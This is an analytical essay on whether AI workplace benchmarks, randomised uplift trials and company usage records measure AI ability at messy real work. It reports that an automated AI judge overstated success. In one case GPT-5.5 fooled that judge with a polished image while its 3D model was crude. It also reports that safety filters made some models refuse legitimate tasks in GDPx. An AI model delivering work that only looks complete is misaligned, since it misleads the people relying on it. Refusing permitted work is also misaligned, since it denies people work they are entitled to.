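| Remote Labor Index (October 2025) | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | 240 projects, mostly past jobs by freelancers | 2.5% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (June 2026) | XLANG Lab and collaborators | 108 computer workflows, mostly written by trained annotators | 20.6% |
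| Agents' Last Exam (June 2026) | Researchers led from the University of California, Berkeley | 1,490 tasks, many from experts' past projects | Under 10% on the hardest tier |
| GDPx (November 2026) | SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on chips and AI | Tasks in 11 high-value fields, made with 14 data companies | 12% |

The scores don't rank the tests by difficulty, because each test has its own definition of success.

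### Where the projects come from

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, bought finished projects from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork for an average of $41 each. Each project includes the brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. The projects include 3D product models, floor plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200 to produce.

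For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write tasks in 44 occupations. OpenAI aimed to cover most of the work activities in each occupation, but the audit figures for economists show how far short of that an occupational benchmark can fall.

OSWorld 2.0 is less directly tied to paid work. According to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a small group of trained annotators produced about 90% of the tasks, after learning each field from tutorials, documentation and the software itself. Interviews with practitioners produced good tasks but cost too much to do at scale. The workflows still include complications that most benchmarks leave out. In one, the AI must file an expense claim through an outdated website, find the right amount among messy receipts, respond to an email that changes the task halfway through, and ask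 the user about an inconsistency.

All these tests exclude work that their designers could not score. The Remote Labor Index started from Upwork's 64 categories of work and ended with 23. Mazeika and colleagues left out tutoring because it needs a client, project management because it needs a team, and search-engine optimisation because the results take time to appear. They also left out back-end programming, which reviewers could not easily assess in a web browser. Excluding it probably lowered scores, since AI is relatively good at programming.

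Agents' Last Exam has the strictest rule for accepting tasks. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) asked experts for projects that had taken them days or weeks, but accepted only those whose output could be graded by a program or with an unambiguous rubric. They would reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" but accept a task to reproduce a particular existing game, because a program can compare the maps and characters with the original. As in MirrorCode, the AI doesn't have to decide what is worth building.

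Agents' Last Exam argues that progress in a field tends to accelerate once the field has a widely used, verifiable test, and that deployment often comes next. It states the hope that its own test will have both effects. If the first claim is right, scores on the test may rise faster than ability at the work the test had to leave out.

### What the instructions supply

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval's prompts give the full context of a task, but at work it often takes effort to find out what the task is. The prompts may explain where to find data in the attached files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. In one experiment, the researchers cut this material until the prompts were 42% of their original length on average. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

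Claude Opus 4.1 scored 47.6% at launch, meaning that its work was at least as good as a professional's on that share of tasks, after someone else had worked out what was needed and written it down. The score may be a fair guide to what AI can do in jobs where that preparation is a small part, but it leaves out much of the work of a consultant who spends a week finding out what the client wants.

The Remote Labor Index uses real briefs, but it mostly does not test this missing part. The freelancer who had done each job supplied the brief and files. Mazeika and colleagues took this as assurance that the materials were sufficient, and they asked for anything missing. Scale AI says it chose freelance work partly because the projects are complete and self-contained. The AI gets less guidance on method than in GDPval, but it does not have to extract requirements from a client or find a file that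 nobody mentioned. A score on the index measures how often AI could replace a freelancer once the client has written a usable brief.

GPT-5 scored 39.0% on GDPval and 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index. Both tests supply the necessary information, so missing context can't explain much of the difference. More likely causes are the kinds of files involved, the length of the projects and the grading standard.

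Some newer tests make the AI look for the information it needs. OSWorld 2.0 includes a simulated user who knows certain facts and reveals them only if asked. ShellBench places personal tasks among emails, calendars, outdated information and phishing attempts. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, reports, for example, that agents failed to allow for picking up a child from school in 79.5% of cases. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but it succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half of the tasks.

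### Who decides whether the work is good enough

In the Remote Labor Index, three people compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed marking schemes, but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards, especially in design.

The researchers report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but agreement would be high even by chance because nearly all the work failed. Two people who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree on about 95% of them. The researchers did recheck every success, so careless passes did not inflate the low launch score.

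GDPval's graders are professionals in the relevant occupation, who rank unlabelled pieces of work and spend more than an hour on each comparison. They agreed with one another 71% of the time. The main score is how often the AI's work beat or tied with the human's, so usable work can lose. Other experts later rated GPT-5's losing work. Their most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", but they found about 29% of it bad or catastrophic. If that rate holds for all its losses, GPT-5 lost on 61% of tasks but its work was unfit for use on only about 18%.

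The most useful evidence on growth comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (2026), which describes an AI judge meant to replace the human evaluators. The judge opens and inspects the files, then decides whether a client would accept them. Its makers tuned it until it agreed with people on the combined success rate of four earlier models, then applied it to two newer ones.

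| Models | Success rate by people | Success rate by AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models, combined | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The success rate rose about 2.5-fold between the earlier models and Opus 4.8 when people graded the work, and about sixfold when the automatic scorer did. Both graded the same work on the same projects, so the automatic scorer exaggerated progress as well as the level of success. The comparison covers only two new models, but it addresses step 6 (that rising scores overstate how fast AI is improving at the target work) more directly than METR's study with maintainers.

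One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how work can fool such a judge. The brief asked for a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking image made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. Anyone who opened the 3D model in the right software would have noticed. Even so, the judge ranked the AI models in nearly the right order.

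OSWorld 2.0 and Agents' Last Exam mainly use programs to score work. In OSWorld 2.0, a language model decides about 11.5% of the total score, using yes-or-no checklists to judge, for example, whether an email is appropriate. When the range of acceptable answers was too wide to check reliably, the team made the instructions more precise or removed the task.

### Why a first score can be low

A low score at launch may partly reflect strict scoring, so it does not prove that AI is bad at messy work. OSWorld 2.0 checks an average of 27 points per workflow and uses full completion as its main measure. In the same set of runs, Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed 20.6% of workflows and earned 54.8% in partial credit. Comparing a later model's partial credit with the original 20.6% would make a change of measure look like a large improvement.

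The two figures together imply that the workflows Opus 4.8 failed to complete earned about 43% of the available credit on average. That work might be nearly useless, since a correctly filled-in expense claim isn't reimbursed until someone submits it. But the strict measure conceals progress. In an invented example where each workflow has 27 independent checks, a model that passes each check 90% of the time completes 6% of workflows. At 95% it completes 25%, and at 98% it completes 58%. Small, steady improvement on each check can therefore produce a low score at first and then a very fast rise.

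Task length is another possible cause. Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a cleaned-up version of the original OSWorld, whose median task takes a person about two minutes, compared with 1.6 hours in the new version. The new version's makers report that full completion falls towards zero on the longest workflows while partial credit stays high. GDPval's win rates also fall as tasks get longer. On the Remote Labor Index, however, success does not fall as the time professionals needed rises. AI can make digital art that would take a person hours, but it can't yet transcribe a piece of music that a skilled person could transcribe quickly. The Center for AI Safety therefore does not calculate time horizons from the index. This is a problem for using METR's time horizons to predict how soon AI will do remote work in general.

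*GDPx* shows how much scores can depend on selecting difficult tasks. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) discuss the expertise needed to write tasks that the best models solve less than 20% of the time. The best model scored 12%, and nearly every model scored zero on the finance and legal tasks. These scores are close to what the makers intended, so they are weak evidence of how well AI does ordinary legal work. Some models also lost points because safety filters made them refuse tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. The fields were not meant to represent the economy either. Kan and colleagues chose them from the few sectors where they expect AI to earn its first trillion dollars of revenue, leaving out government, real estate and insurance.

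The Remote Labor Index has less of this problem. Its projects were filtered for whether evaluators could assess them, but their average completion time matches that of a random sample of Upwork jobs. The low score of 2.5% at launch was due in large part to weak skills with images, video and design software, rather than an inability to handle vague instructions or untidy work. About 46% of deliverables were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% included corrupt or unusable files. One AI supplied an eight-second video when the brief asked for eight minutes, an error that a program could have caught.

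Agents' Last Exam supports the same conclusion, because its results are checkable and its scores were still low. Codex, running on GPT-5.5, scored 82% on Terminal-Bench but under 10% on the hardest tier of the new test. The average across the main systems was below 1%. The tasks are long and involve professional software with menus and windows, which AI systems may simply have been trained on less.

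OSWorld 2.0 gives the best evidence that messiness also matters. It found that agents handled individual clicks and commands well but forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped checks on their work. They did worst when they had to infer unstated facts.

### How fast scores rose

The best score on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5% in October 2025, 4.17% with Claude Opus 4.6, and 15.8% with Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. According to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% by 10 November. That is about 99 of 240 projects, up from six in October 2025.

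Some of the rise in scores comes from better test conditions. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives a limit of $30 per project for the original tests. By July, it was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. The Center for AI Safety had also added professional software, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI that criticised the first one's work until it improved. The Center did not report how much each change contributed. These conditions are closer to how companies use AI, so the later scores are probably better estimates of current ability, but the rise overstates the improvement in the models.

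The odds of success, meaning the number of successes per failure, make this easier to compare with tidier tests. A rise from 90% to 95%, for example, halves the failures and so roughly doubles the odds.

| Test | First best score | Later best score | Months between | Growth in odds per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% | 41.3% | 12 | About 30% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 23.3% | 80.3% | 8 | About 40% |
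| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 5% | 97.6% | 14 | About 60% |

On this scale, progress on freelance projects has been rapid, but slower than on two of the best-known checkable tests. The comparison is crude because the conditions of all three tests changed along the way, copied solutions inflated scores on SWE-Bench Pro, and a single problem can shift the odds a lot when a score is near 100%. The figure for the Remote Labor Index also depends heavily on one model. If the latest score were instead the 21.3% of November's runner-up, Claude Opus 5.5, the growth would be about 20% a month.

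Even a rate of 20% a month is hard to reconcile with the view that AI is improving only at work that is easy to check. A person has to judge three-dimensional models and animated advertisements, and AI went from almost never satisfying that person to satisfying them on a fifth or more of projects. The figures fit better with a moderate growth gap, in which AI improves at both kinds of work but faster at the kind that is easy to check.

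The Center for AI Safety reports that the best score doubles every three months and says that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. At that rate, the score would pass 100% in about four months, so the doubling has to stop soon. The organisation warns about the risks of AI and uses the index in its public campaign on job losses, as its *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* explains, so it has a reason to emphasise rapid automation. OpenAI has an interest in GDPval too, though it published results in which a competitor's model came first.

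The index also can't show how fast AI is improving at finding out what a job requires, because its briefs already contain that information. Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work come closer to measuring this. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) used recurring tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, for which the AI had to gather context. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% of the marks on average. The following month, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2, which leads on freelance projects, and the two models that top the Epoch Capabilities Index. As with OSWorld 2.0, one result is partial credit and the other is measured against a threshold, so they don't show whether AI got closer to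 doing the job between October and November.

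## Randomised trials of people working with AI

The workplace tests measure what an AI can deliver by itself. Most people who use AI at work still do part of the job themselves, so they care about uplift, meaning how much AI improves their work. The most reliable way to measure uplift is a randomised trial, which randomly assigns AI to some workers or tasks. If workers chose for themselves, they would use AI on the tasks that suit it, and those tasks might have gone quickly without it.

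### Sixteen developers in their own projects

In the best-known trial, which METR ran from February to June 2025, 16 experienced programmers did 246 real tasks in open-source projects they already worked on (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). On average, they had contributed to their project for five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had very high standards for new contributions.

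Each developer listed issues they wanted to work on, splitting any that would take more than two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use generative AI on that issue. When it was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Another contributor usually reviewed the finished work, and the developer made any changes the reviewer asked for. The developers reported their own times, including time spent on those changes.

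This design avoids two common faults. The issues existed before they were randomly assigned, so AI could not make a developer look productive by increasing the number of tasks. The projects' own reviewers decided whether the code was good enough, which made it hard to save time by making it worse.

The developers took 19% longer with AI allowed, and METR (2026) gives a 95% interval of 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages differ by 34%, but random assignment happened to put slightly harder issues in the AI group, judging by the developers' advance forecasts. The 19% comes from a regression that corrects for this.

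The lower end of that interval is close to zero, so the evidence for a slowdown is only moderately strong. The results rule out the expected speed-up much more clearly. The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, while the 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists METR asked predicted 39% and 38% respectively. Benchmarks gave them some reason for optimism, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet could fix well over half of the issues in SWE-bench Verified at the time.

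### Where the time went

Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings, in steps of about ten seconds, and analysed the 74 issues with reliable footage. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the output and doing nothing visible on the screen. No single activity explains the lost time. Waiting for the AI took about 4% of their time, and reviewing and cleaning up its output took about 9%.

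The researchers considered 20 possible causes and found support for five. The developers expected too much of the AI, and they knew their projects so well that it had less to add. The projects were large and complex. The AI was unreliable, as developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and most said they made major changes to its code. It also lacked the unwritten knowledge of the project that the developers had built up over years. METR warned that the trial was too small for firm comparisons within it, so this evidence is only suggestive.

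The fifth cause bears directly on benchmarks. The trial included issues that a maintainer can finish in an hour because they remember why somebody wrote the code that way. Benchmark makers rewrite or throw out issues of this kind.

The trial's data weaken some obvious objections to it. Developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and there was no clear sign of learning over the first 30 to 50 hours. Those who said they had overused AI because they were in a study slowed down about as much as everyone else. Developers rarely broke the rule against using AI, with three cases in 54 recordings.

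The developers were always free not to use the AI. If they had judged correctly when it would save time, and cared only about time, permission to use it could not have slowed them down on average. They must therefore have used it on many tasks where it slowed them down, because they misjudged whether it would save time or because they liked working with it.

AI could perhaps have saved the developers time. METR (2025) reviewed AI agents' independent attempts at some of these issues and estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make an attempt mergeable, compared with the 1.3 hours the whole task had taken. But the reviewers could compare the attempts with the finished human version, while a developer who receives the AI's code must first find out what is wrong with it.

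One participant maintains a program that imitates much of a web browser so that other programmers can test their code automatically. He completed 19 tasks, nine of them with AI allowed, and published an account of the work. His worst overruns came with AI. One speed optimisation took just over four hours instead of his estimated 30 minutes, and a batch of tests took more than four hours instead of one. He does not treat these overruns as proof of anything, because his estimates without AI were also wrong in both directions.

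In his account, he asked an agent to write many similar tests, and it kept departing from the project's conventions even though the neighbouring folders had plenty of examples. For instance, it left out links to the bugs that the tests covered. He refined the instructions until the agent produced three or four good tests in a row, but then it went wrong again. When he asked for code that followed a published web standard, one model repeatedly added a numbered constant that the standard does not contain, apparently because older parts of the standard have similar constants.

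These faults would hardly matter in a throwaway project, but they required constant checking in a million lines of code that one person has to keep consistent. He thought he would have done better to write detailed descriptions of all nine tasks and run nine agents at once, reviewing one agent's work while the others continued.

### Feeling faster

After the trial, the developers estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%. The averages imply that a task that would have taken an hour without AI took 71 minutes with it but felt like 48 minutes.

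The same people were fairly good at predicting which issues would take longer, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times both with AI and without it. But nobody did the same issue twice, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Even after hours of use, their estimate of the time AI saved fell only from 24% before the trial to 20% after it.

Developers probably misjudged their speed partly because AI made the work feel easier. Some said it was less tiring, and many went on using Cursor afterwards. The browser maintainer enjoyed repetitive work more when he made a game of getting the agent to do everything, though he didn't think it was quicker. People may reasonably prefer work that is slower but easier, but their impressions of speed are then a poor check on a benchmark. On average, developers here thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed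 them down, and their estimates were off by a factor of about 1.5. METR (2026) tried to limit this problem in a later survey of technical workers by asking about speed and value separately.

### Earlier trials on tidier work

Before METR's result, trials had mostly found that AI made programmers faster. The best known is from 2023, when Sida Peng and colleagues had 95 freelance programmers write a basic web server in JavaScript. About half of them had GitHub Copilot, which then suggested code as the programmer typed, and they finished in 56% less time. Some of the researchers worked for GitHub, which sells Copilot. The exercise was close to a benchmark task, with automatic tests that the programmers could see and their program had to pass. Becker and colleagues object that it is unlike most software work and probably resembles much of the AI's training data.

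Cui and colleagues combined three randomised trials of 4,867 developers doing their ordinary work at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers with Copilot completed about 26% more pull requests, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. If their hours did not change, each pull request took about 21% less time.

| Trial | Work | AI tool | Change in time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
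| Peng and colleagues | One self-contained exercise | Copilot | 56% less |
| Cui and colleagues | Everyday work in large firms | Copilot | About 21% less (converted from pull requests) |
| Becker and colleagues | Issues in the developers' own mature projects | Mostly Cursor with Claude | 19% more |

The uplift from AI shrinks down the table as the work gets messier, which is what one would expect if AI does best on tractable tasks. However, the three trials also differ in almost every other way.

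The studies measured productivity differently. Becker and colleagues point out that AI can raise the number of pull requests without any gain in productivity if developers split the same work into smaller pieces. In their own trial, with AI allowed, developers wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour that they had forecast the work would take. They also took 19% longer, so they wrote roughly 24% more lines per hour worked. A study that measured productivity by lines of code would have reported a gain from this trial, even though the developers slowed down.

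The participants' experience also differed. Peng's freelancers were writing something small from scratch, while METR's developers were working on code they knew extremely well. Several studies have found that less experienced workers gain more from AI, so the decline might reflect differences in the workers as much as in their tasks. The effects of expertise and of how tidy the task is are also hard to separate, because a task that depends on unwritten knowledge is easy only for people who have that knowledge.

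Well-defined tasks do not reliably produce big gains either. Becker and colleagues cite another trial, in which AI cut the time spent on artificial coding tasks by 21%. My conversion of Cui's figure suggests about the same saving for everyday work.

A cleaner test would give the same people the same tool and randomise whether each task was tidy or messy. None of these trials did that, so they support the idea that uplift shrinks on messier work but do not establish it.

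### The rerun and the missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. They worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects, some of which were smaller and newer than those in the first trial. By then many developers used coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR published the results in February 2026. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI allowed, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with a confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more.

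At face value, this means AI went from slowing developers down to speeding them up in under a year, but neither interval excludes zero, and METR calls the data an unreliable signal. This is mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part because the coin flip would have made them do half their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part told METR they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said he avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

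This biases the trial against AI. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take an hour with or without AI, and a tenth like the one just described. A regression that gives every task equal weight would show an average reduction in completion time of 21%. If the developer withholds the tenth task from the trial, the regression would show no reduction. The omission matters even more when measured in total hours, because AI would have cut the total from 29 hours to 11.

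The tasks on which AI would have saved the most time were the least likely to be included in the trial, so the measured uplift is too low. In the formula for benchmark bias, this is a negative covariance between a task's chance of inclusion and the time AI would save on it.

Other faults bias the results in the same direction. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they were randomly assigned to complete without AI, and one finished none of these. If they tended to abandon the longest tasks, the recorded times without AI would be too short. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

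TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to estimate how much the missing tasks might matter. The overall speed-up in METR's data was 6%. It was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save them at least an hour, and 5% on the others. The developer who seemed to gain the most had a speed-up of 25%. Assuming that half the tasks and developers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled the high end of the sample, TFD estimated a speed-up of about 20%.

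TFD chose assumptions that favour large speed-ups and does not present 20% as a best guess. The figure could still be too low, because it assumes that the missing tasks resemble the best of those developers submitted, and no task in the sample had a speed-up like a cut from 20 hours to two. Developers' beliefs about what they would have gained are at the other extreme, but beliefs of this kind proved very wrong in 2025. The true uplift could be anywhere from modest to very large.

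Developers had much less reason to withhold tasks in early 2025, when AI was weaker, so this selection bias probably affected the first trial less than the second. Uplift therefore probably grew more between the trials than their results suggest. METR expects the problem to get worse as AI improves, so a series of such trials could show uplift levelling off while it was still rising.

### Fixing the task

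METR also considered running shorter trials at higher pay, assigning each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it, and giving everyone the same task. The second design would stop developers from withholding individual tasks, but even more of them would probably refuse to take part.

METR's research note *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot trial. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and gave each of them eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The result is preliminary, as METR labels its notes as unpolished and less reviewed than its main research.

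Participants could not choose easier tasks or hold any back, and none had to work without AI. METR counted active human time, so it also did not have to ask people how long an agent had worked in the background.

But the pilot fixed the task, and so lost the main strength of the earlier trials, in which developers brought their own work. Everyone got the same problem with a clear numerical result, the running time of a script, and the developer of a newer model has probably trained it on many similar problems. The 1.8 figure may therefore be a poor guide to uplift on choosing an experiment or explaining an odd result, a weakness the pilot shares with benchmarks.

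The pilot also had no group working without AI. It estimates how much more useful one model was than another, which is evidence about growth in usefulness, but its results are consistent with Opus 4.6 having made people three times faster or no faster at all.

The ratio also depends on when progress slows down. If the people with Opus 4.6 made their last real improvement after five hours, those with Fable 5 would still match their eight-hour result after 4.4 hours. The calculation would still give 1.8, although the Opus 4.6 group had needed only five hours to reach that result. Results at several time points would show whether this happened.

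### Novices in a laboratory

Trials outside software have mostly studied people with little expertise. If the participants' familiarity with the work were the only thing that limited AI's benefit in METR's first trial, novices should gain a lot.

In February 2026, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues published a trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of biology tasks in a real laboratory over the summer of 2025. One group could use leading AI models, and the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

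On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in laboratory work, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in 2025, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. From these scores, one might have expected a beginner with a model like o3 to do far better than one with a search engine.

The two percentages represent about four people in one group and five in the other. A trial this small would more often than not miss even a doubling of the true completion rate. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This result is consistent with either no uplift or a useful amount, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI turns novices into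 experts.

Novices seem to gain more when the work stays on a computer. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary on a study by Zhang and colleagues, reports that AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from 5% to 17%. The commentary stresses that 17% is still poor, but it is more than three times the score without AI. The two studies used different people and tasks, so the comparison is loose. A question on a screen includes the relevant facts, whereas a beginner at the bench may not notice a mistake and so can't ask the AI about it. Bench work also takes manual skill, which a chatbot can do little to help with.

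### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

A trial by Andrew Bean and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in the same month, comes closest to isolating the interaction between a person and an AI. They gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom medical scenarios written by doctors. Each participant had to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from treating it at home to calling an ambulance. The trial randomly assigned participants either to have access to one of three language models or to use whatever source they normally would.

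Given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the people without the models.

The medical content was the same in both setups, so the drop of about 60 points came from the conversation. People often left out important details, and they didn't always pick the right condition when a model suggested it among others. A medical exam question already lists the relevant symptoms in medical language, which patients would otherwise have to describe themselves. Benchmark makers filter software issues in the same way, and here the effect can be measured.

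Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patient, a cheaper substitute for human participants, and found that the simulated conversations did not predict how real people would fail. Tests that rely on a simulated user, such as OSWorld 2.0, may have the same weakness.

The models dated from 2024, and the participants were only imagining that they were ill. A newer model might ask better questions, and a worried patient might type more. But the failure did not come from a lack of medical knowledge, so a higher score on medical exams would not by itself show that later models had fixed it.

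### When success alone does not save time

Uplift and autonomous success can move at quite different speeds, and some simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose that a task takes a person one hour. With AI, they spend *c* hours writing instructions and checking the result. The AI's attempt is usable with probability *q*, and finishing a usable attempt takes *r* hours. Otherwise the person does the task from scratch. The expected time is then

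*T* = *c* + *q* × *r* + (1 − *q*).

AI saves time only if *q* × (1 − *r*) is greater than *c*. With invented values of 0.3 for *c* and 0.1 for *r*, *q* must be greater than 1/3.

| AI's success rate alone | Expected time with AI | Person's speed compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67 minutes | 0.9 times |
| 40% | 56 minutes | 1.1 times |
| 80% | 35 minutes | 1.7 times |
| 100% | 24 minutes | 2.5 times |

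An AI that succeeds on a fifth of tasks makes this person slower. Doubling its success rate brings them roughly back to where they started, even though a benchmark would record a large improvement. A perfect AI makes them only 2.5 times faster, because they still spend 18 minutes on instructions and checks. To speed up further, they would have to reduce the checking, for instance by supervising a reliable model less or by running several tasks at once.

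The arithmetic assumes that people use AI on every task, but someone who can tell in advance which tasks it will manage could use it only on those and would never be slower. It also ignores the help people give the AI. An AI that fails alone because it lacks a client's file may succeed when a person supplies it, so uplift can be larger than the AI's own success rate would suggest. Uplift trials measure the combined effect of these factors, including whether people know what to ask and whether they trust the answer too much, all of which autonomous tests leave out.

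People's familiarity with a project also matters. METR based its time horizons on how long tasks took professionals who were new to the projects, whereas the developers in its first trial had worked on theirs for years. An AI that can do an hour of a newcomer's work may save a maintainer only a few minutes, so a long time horizon and a slowdown in the trial can both be correct.

Autonomous tests can measure things that uplift cannot. A company can run a thousand copies of an agent overnight, and how much faster one person works with AI doesn't measure what those copies produce. A person may also be unable to do a task without AI, which leaves no unaided time to compare against. Nor does a person's speed with AI show whether AI could run a research project or a cyberattack without people.

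The LessWrong forum post *cyborg uplift studies* argues that knowing how what an AI can do alone relates to what a person can do with it would be very useful for forecasting, but that good data on this do not exist. Such data will get harder to collect, because developers who won't give up AI for half their tasks are unlikely to agree to give it up for a whole trial. More trials will therefore probably compare a new model with an older one, as METR's pilot did. These trials can track how fast uplift is growing, but they lack the comparison with unaided work that showed METR's first 16 developers were slower than they thought.

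## Records and surveys of AI use at work

AI companies have records of far more work than any trial could cover, because their staff give agents tasks all day. Nobody designed those tasks as tests, so the records should include some of the untidy work that benchmarks leave out. However, the records have no control group, and the companies decide what to count and publish.

### How OpenAI counts a success

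In September 2026, OpenAI published figures on the tasks that its research staff had given to coding agents since January. An AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have taken. It left out sessions with an uncertain outcome and any monthly figure based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

Nobody timed a person on these tasks, so the grouping depends on a guess about how long they would take. The classifier may also count too many tasks as successes. The AI judge that the Center for AI Safety tried on freelance projects gave the newest models two to three times the success rate that human evaluators did.

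Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes again selects for tractability. Repairing a crashed run gives a clear result, but suggesting a research plan often does not. If AI does worse on tasks without clear results, OpenAI's figures overstate AI's success across all the work staff give it.

Much of the success in September also depended on help. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The November update reports what agents finished on their own:

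| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The odds of success on OpenAI's in-house tasks rose by about 16% a month for the shorter tasks and 20% for the longer ones. The odds implied by the best score rose by about 30% a month on the Remote Labor Index and 60% on FrontierMath Tier 4. We would expect slower progress on in-house work if AI improves faster on tractable tasks (step 5 of the argument). But the comparison is loose, because OpenAI's figures average over whatever its staff were using, while the other two follow the best model available.

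### Which tasks staff hand over

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may come from researchers delegating different tasks. The effect could be large, because success varies so much with the kind of work. The table combines rates from OpenAI, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Its rows may overlap, because some are broad categories and others are single tasks.

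| Kind of work | Success by agents alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to serve finished models | 25% |

Suppose staff gave agents only two kinds of work, monitoring and serving code, with a fixed success rate for each. If monitoring grew from none to 39% of requests, the average success rate would rise from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the AI. The real shift was surely smaller, but it seems to have gone in this direction. OpenAI reported in September that agents' output had grown in every category since January, and singled out technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work at the top of the table.

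Changes in what staff delegate can also hide progress. OpenAI says that staff increasingly hand over higher-level and longer tasks. If they now give agents the harder three-hour tasks they used to do themselves, the success rate on three-hour tasks will rise more slowly than the AI improves. Comparing success rates within each kind of work would remove some of this uncertainty, but it would not show how the AI would have done on tasks that nobody gave it.

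The table doesn't fit the simplest version of the claim, because how easily a program can check a task is a poor guide to which tasks AI does well inside OpenAI. Agents do worst at serving code, even though a program can check whether it runs and how fast. They succeed at more than two-thirds of communication tasks, which usually need a reader to judge them. The classifier may pass weak prose, or the communication tasks may be easier. Serving code probably also depends on a large private codebase that agents don't know well.

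### Naam's comparison

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses this kind of data to argue against benchmark trends. It gives 80% time horizons of 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes for Google. The Google figure comes from a chart Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. That chart covers a single period, so only OpenAI's data can show growth.

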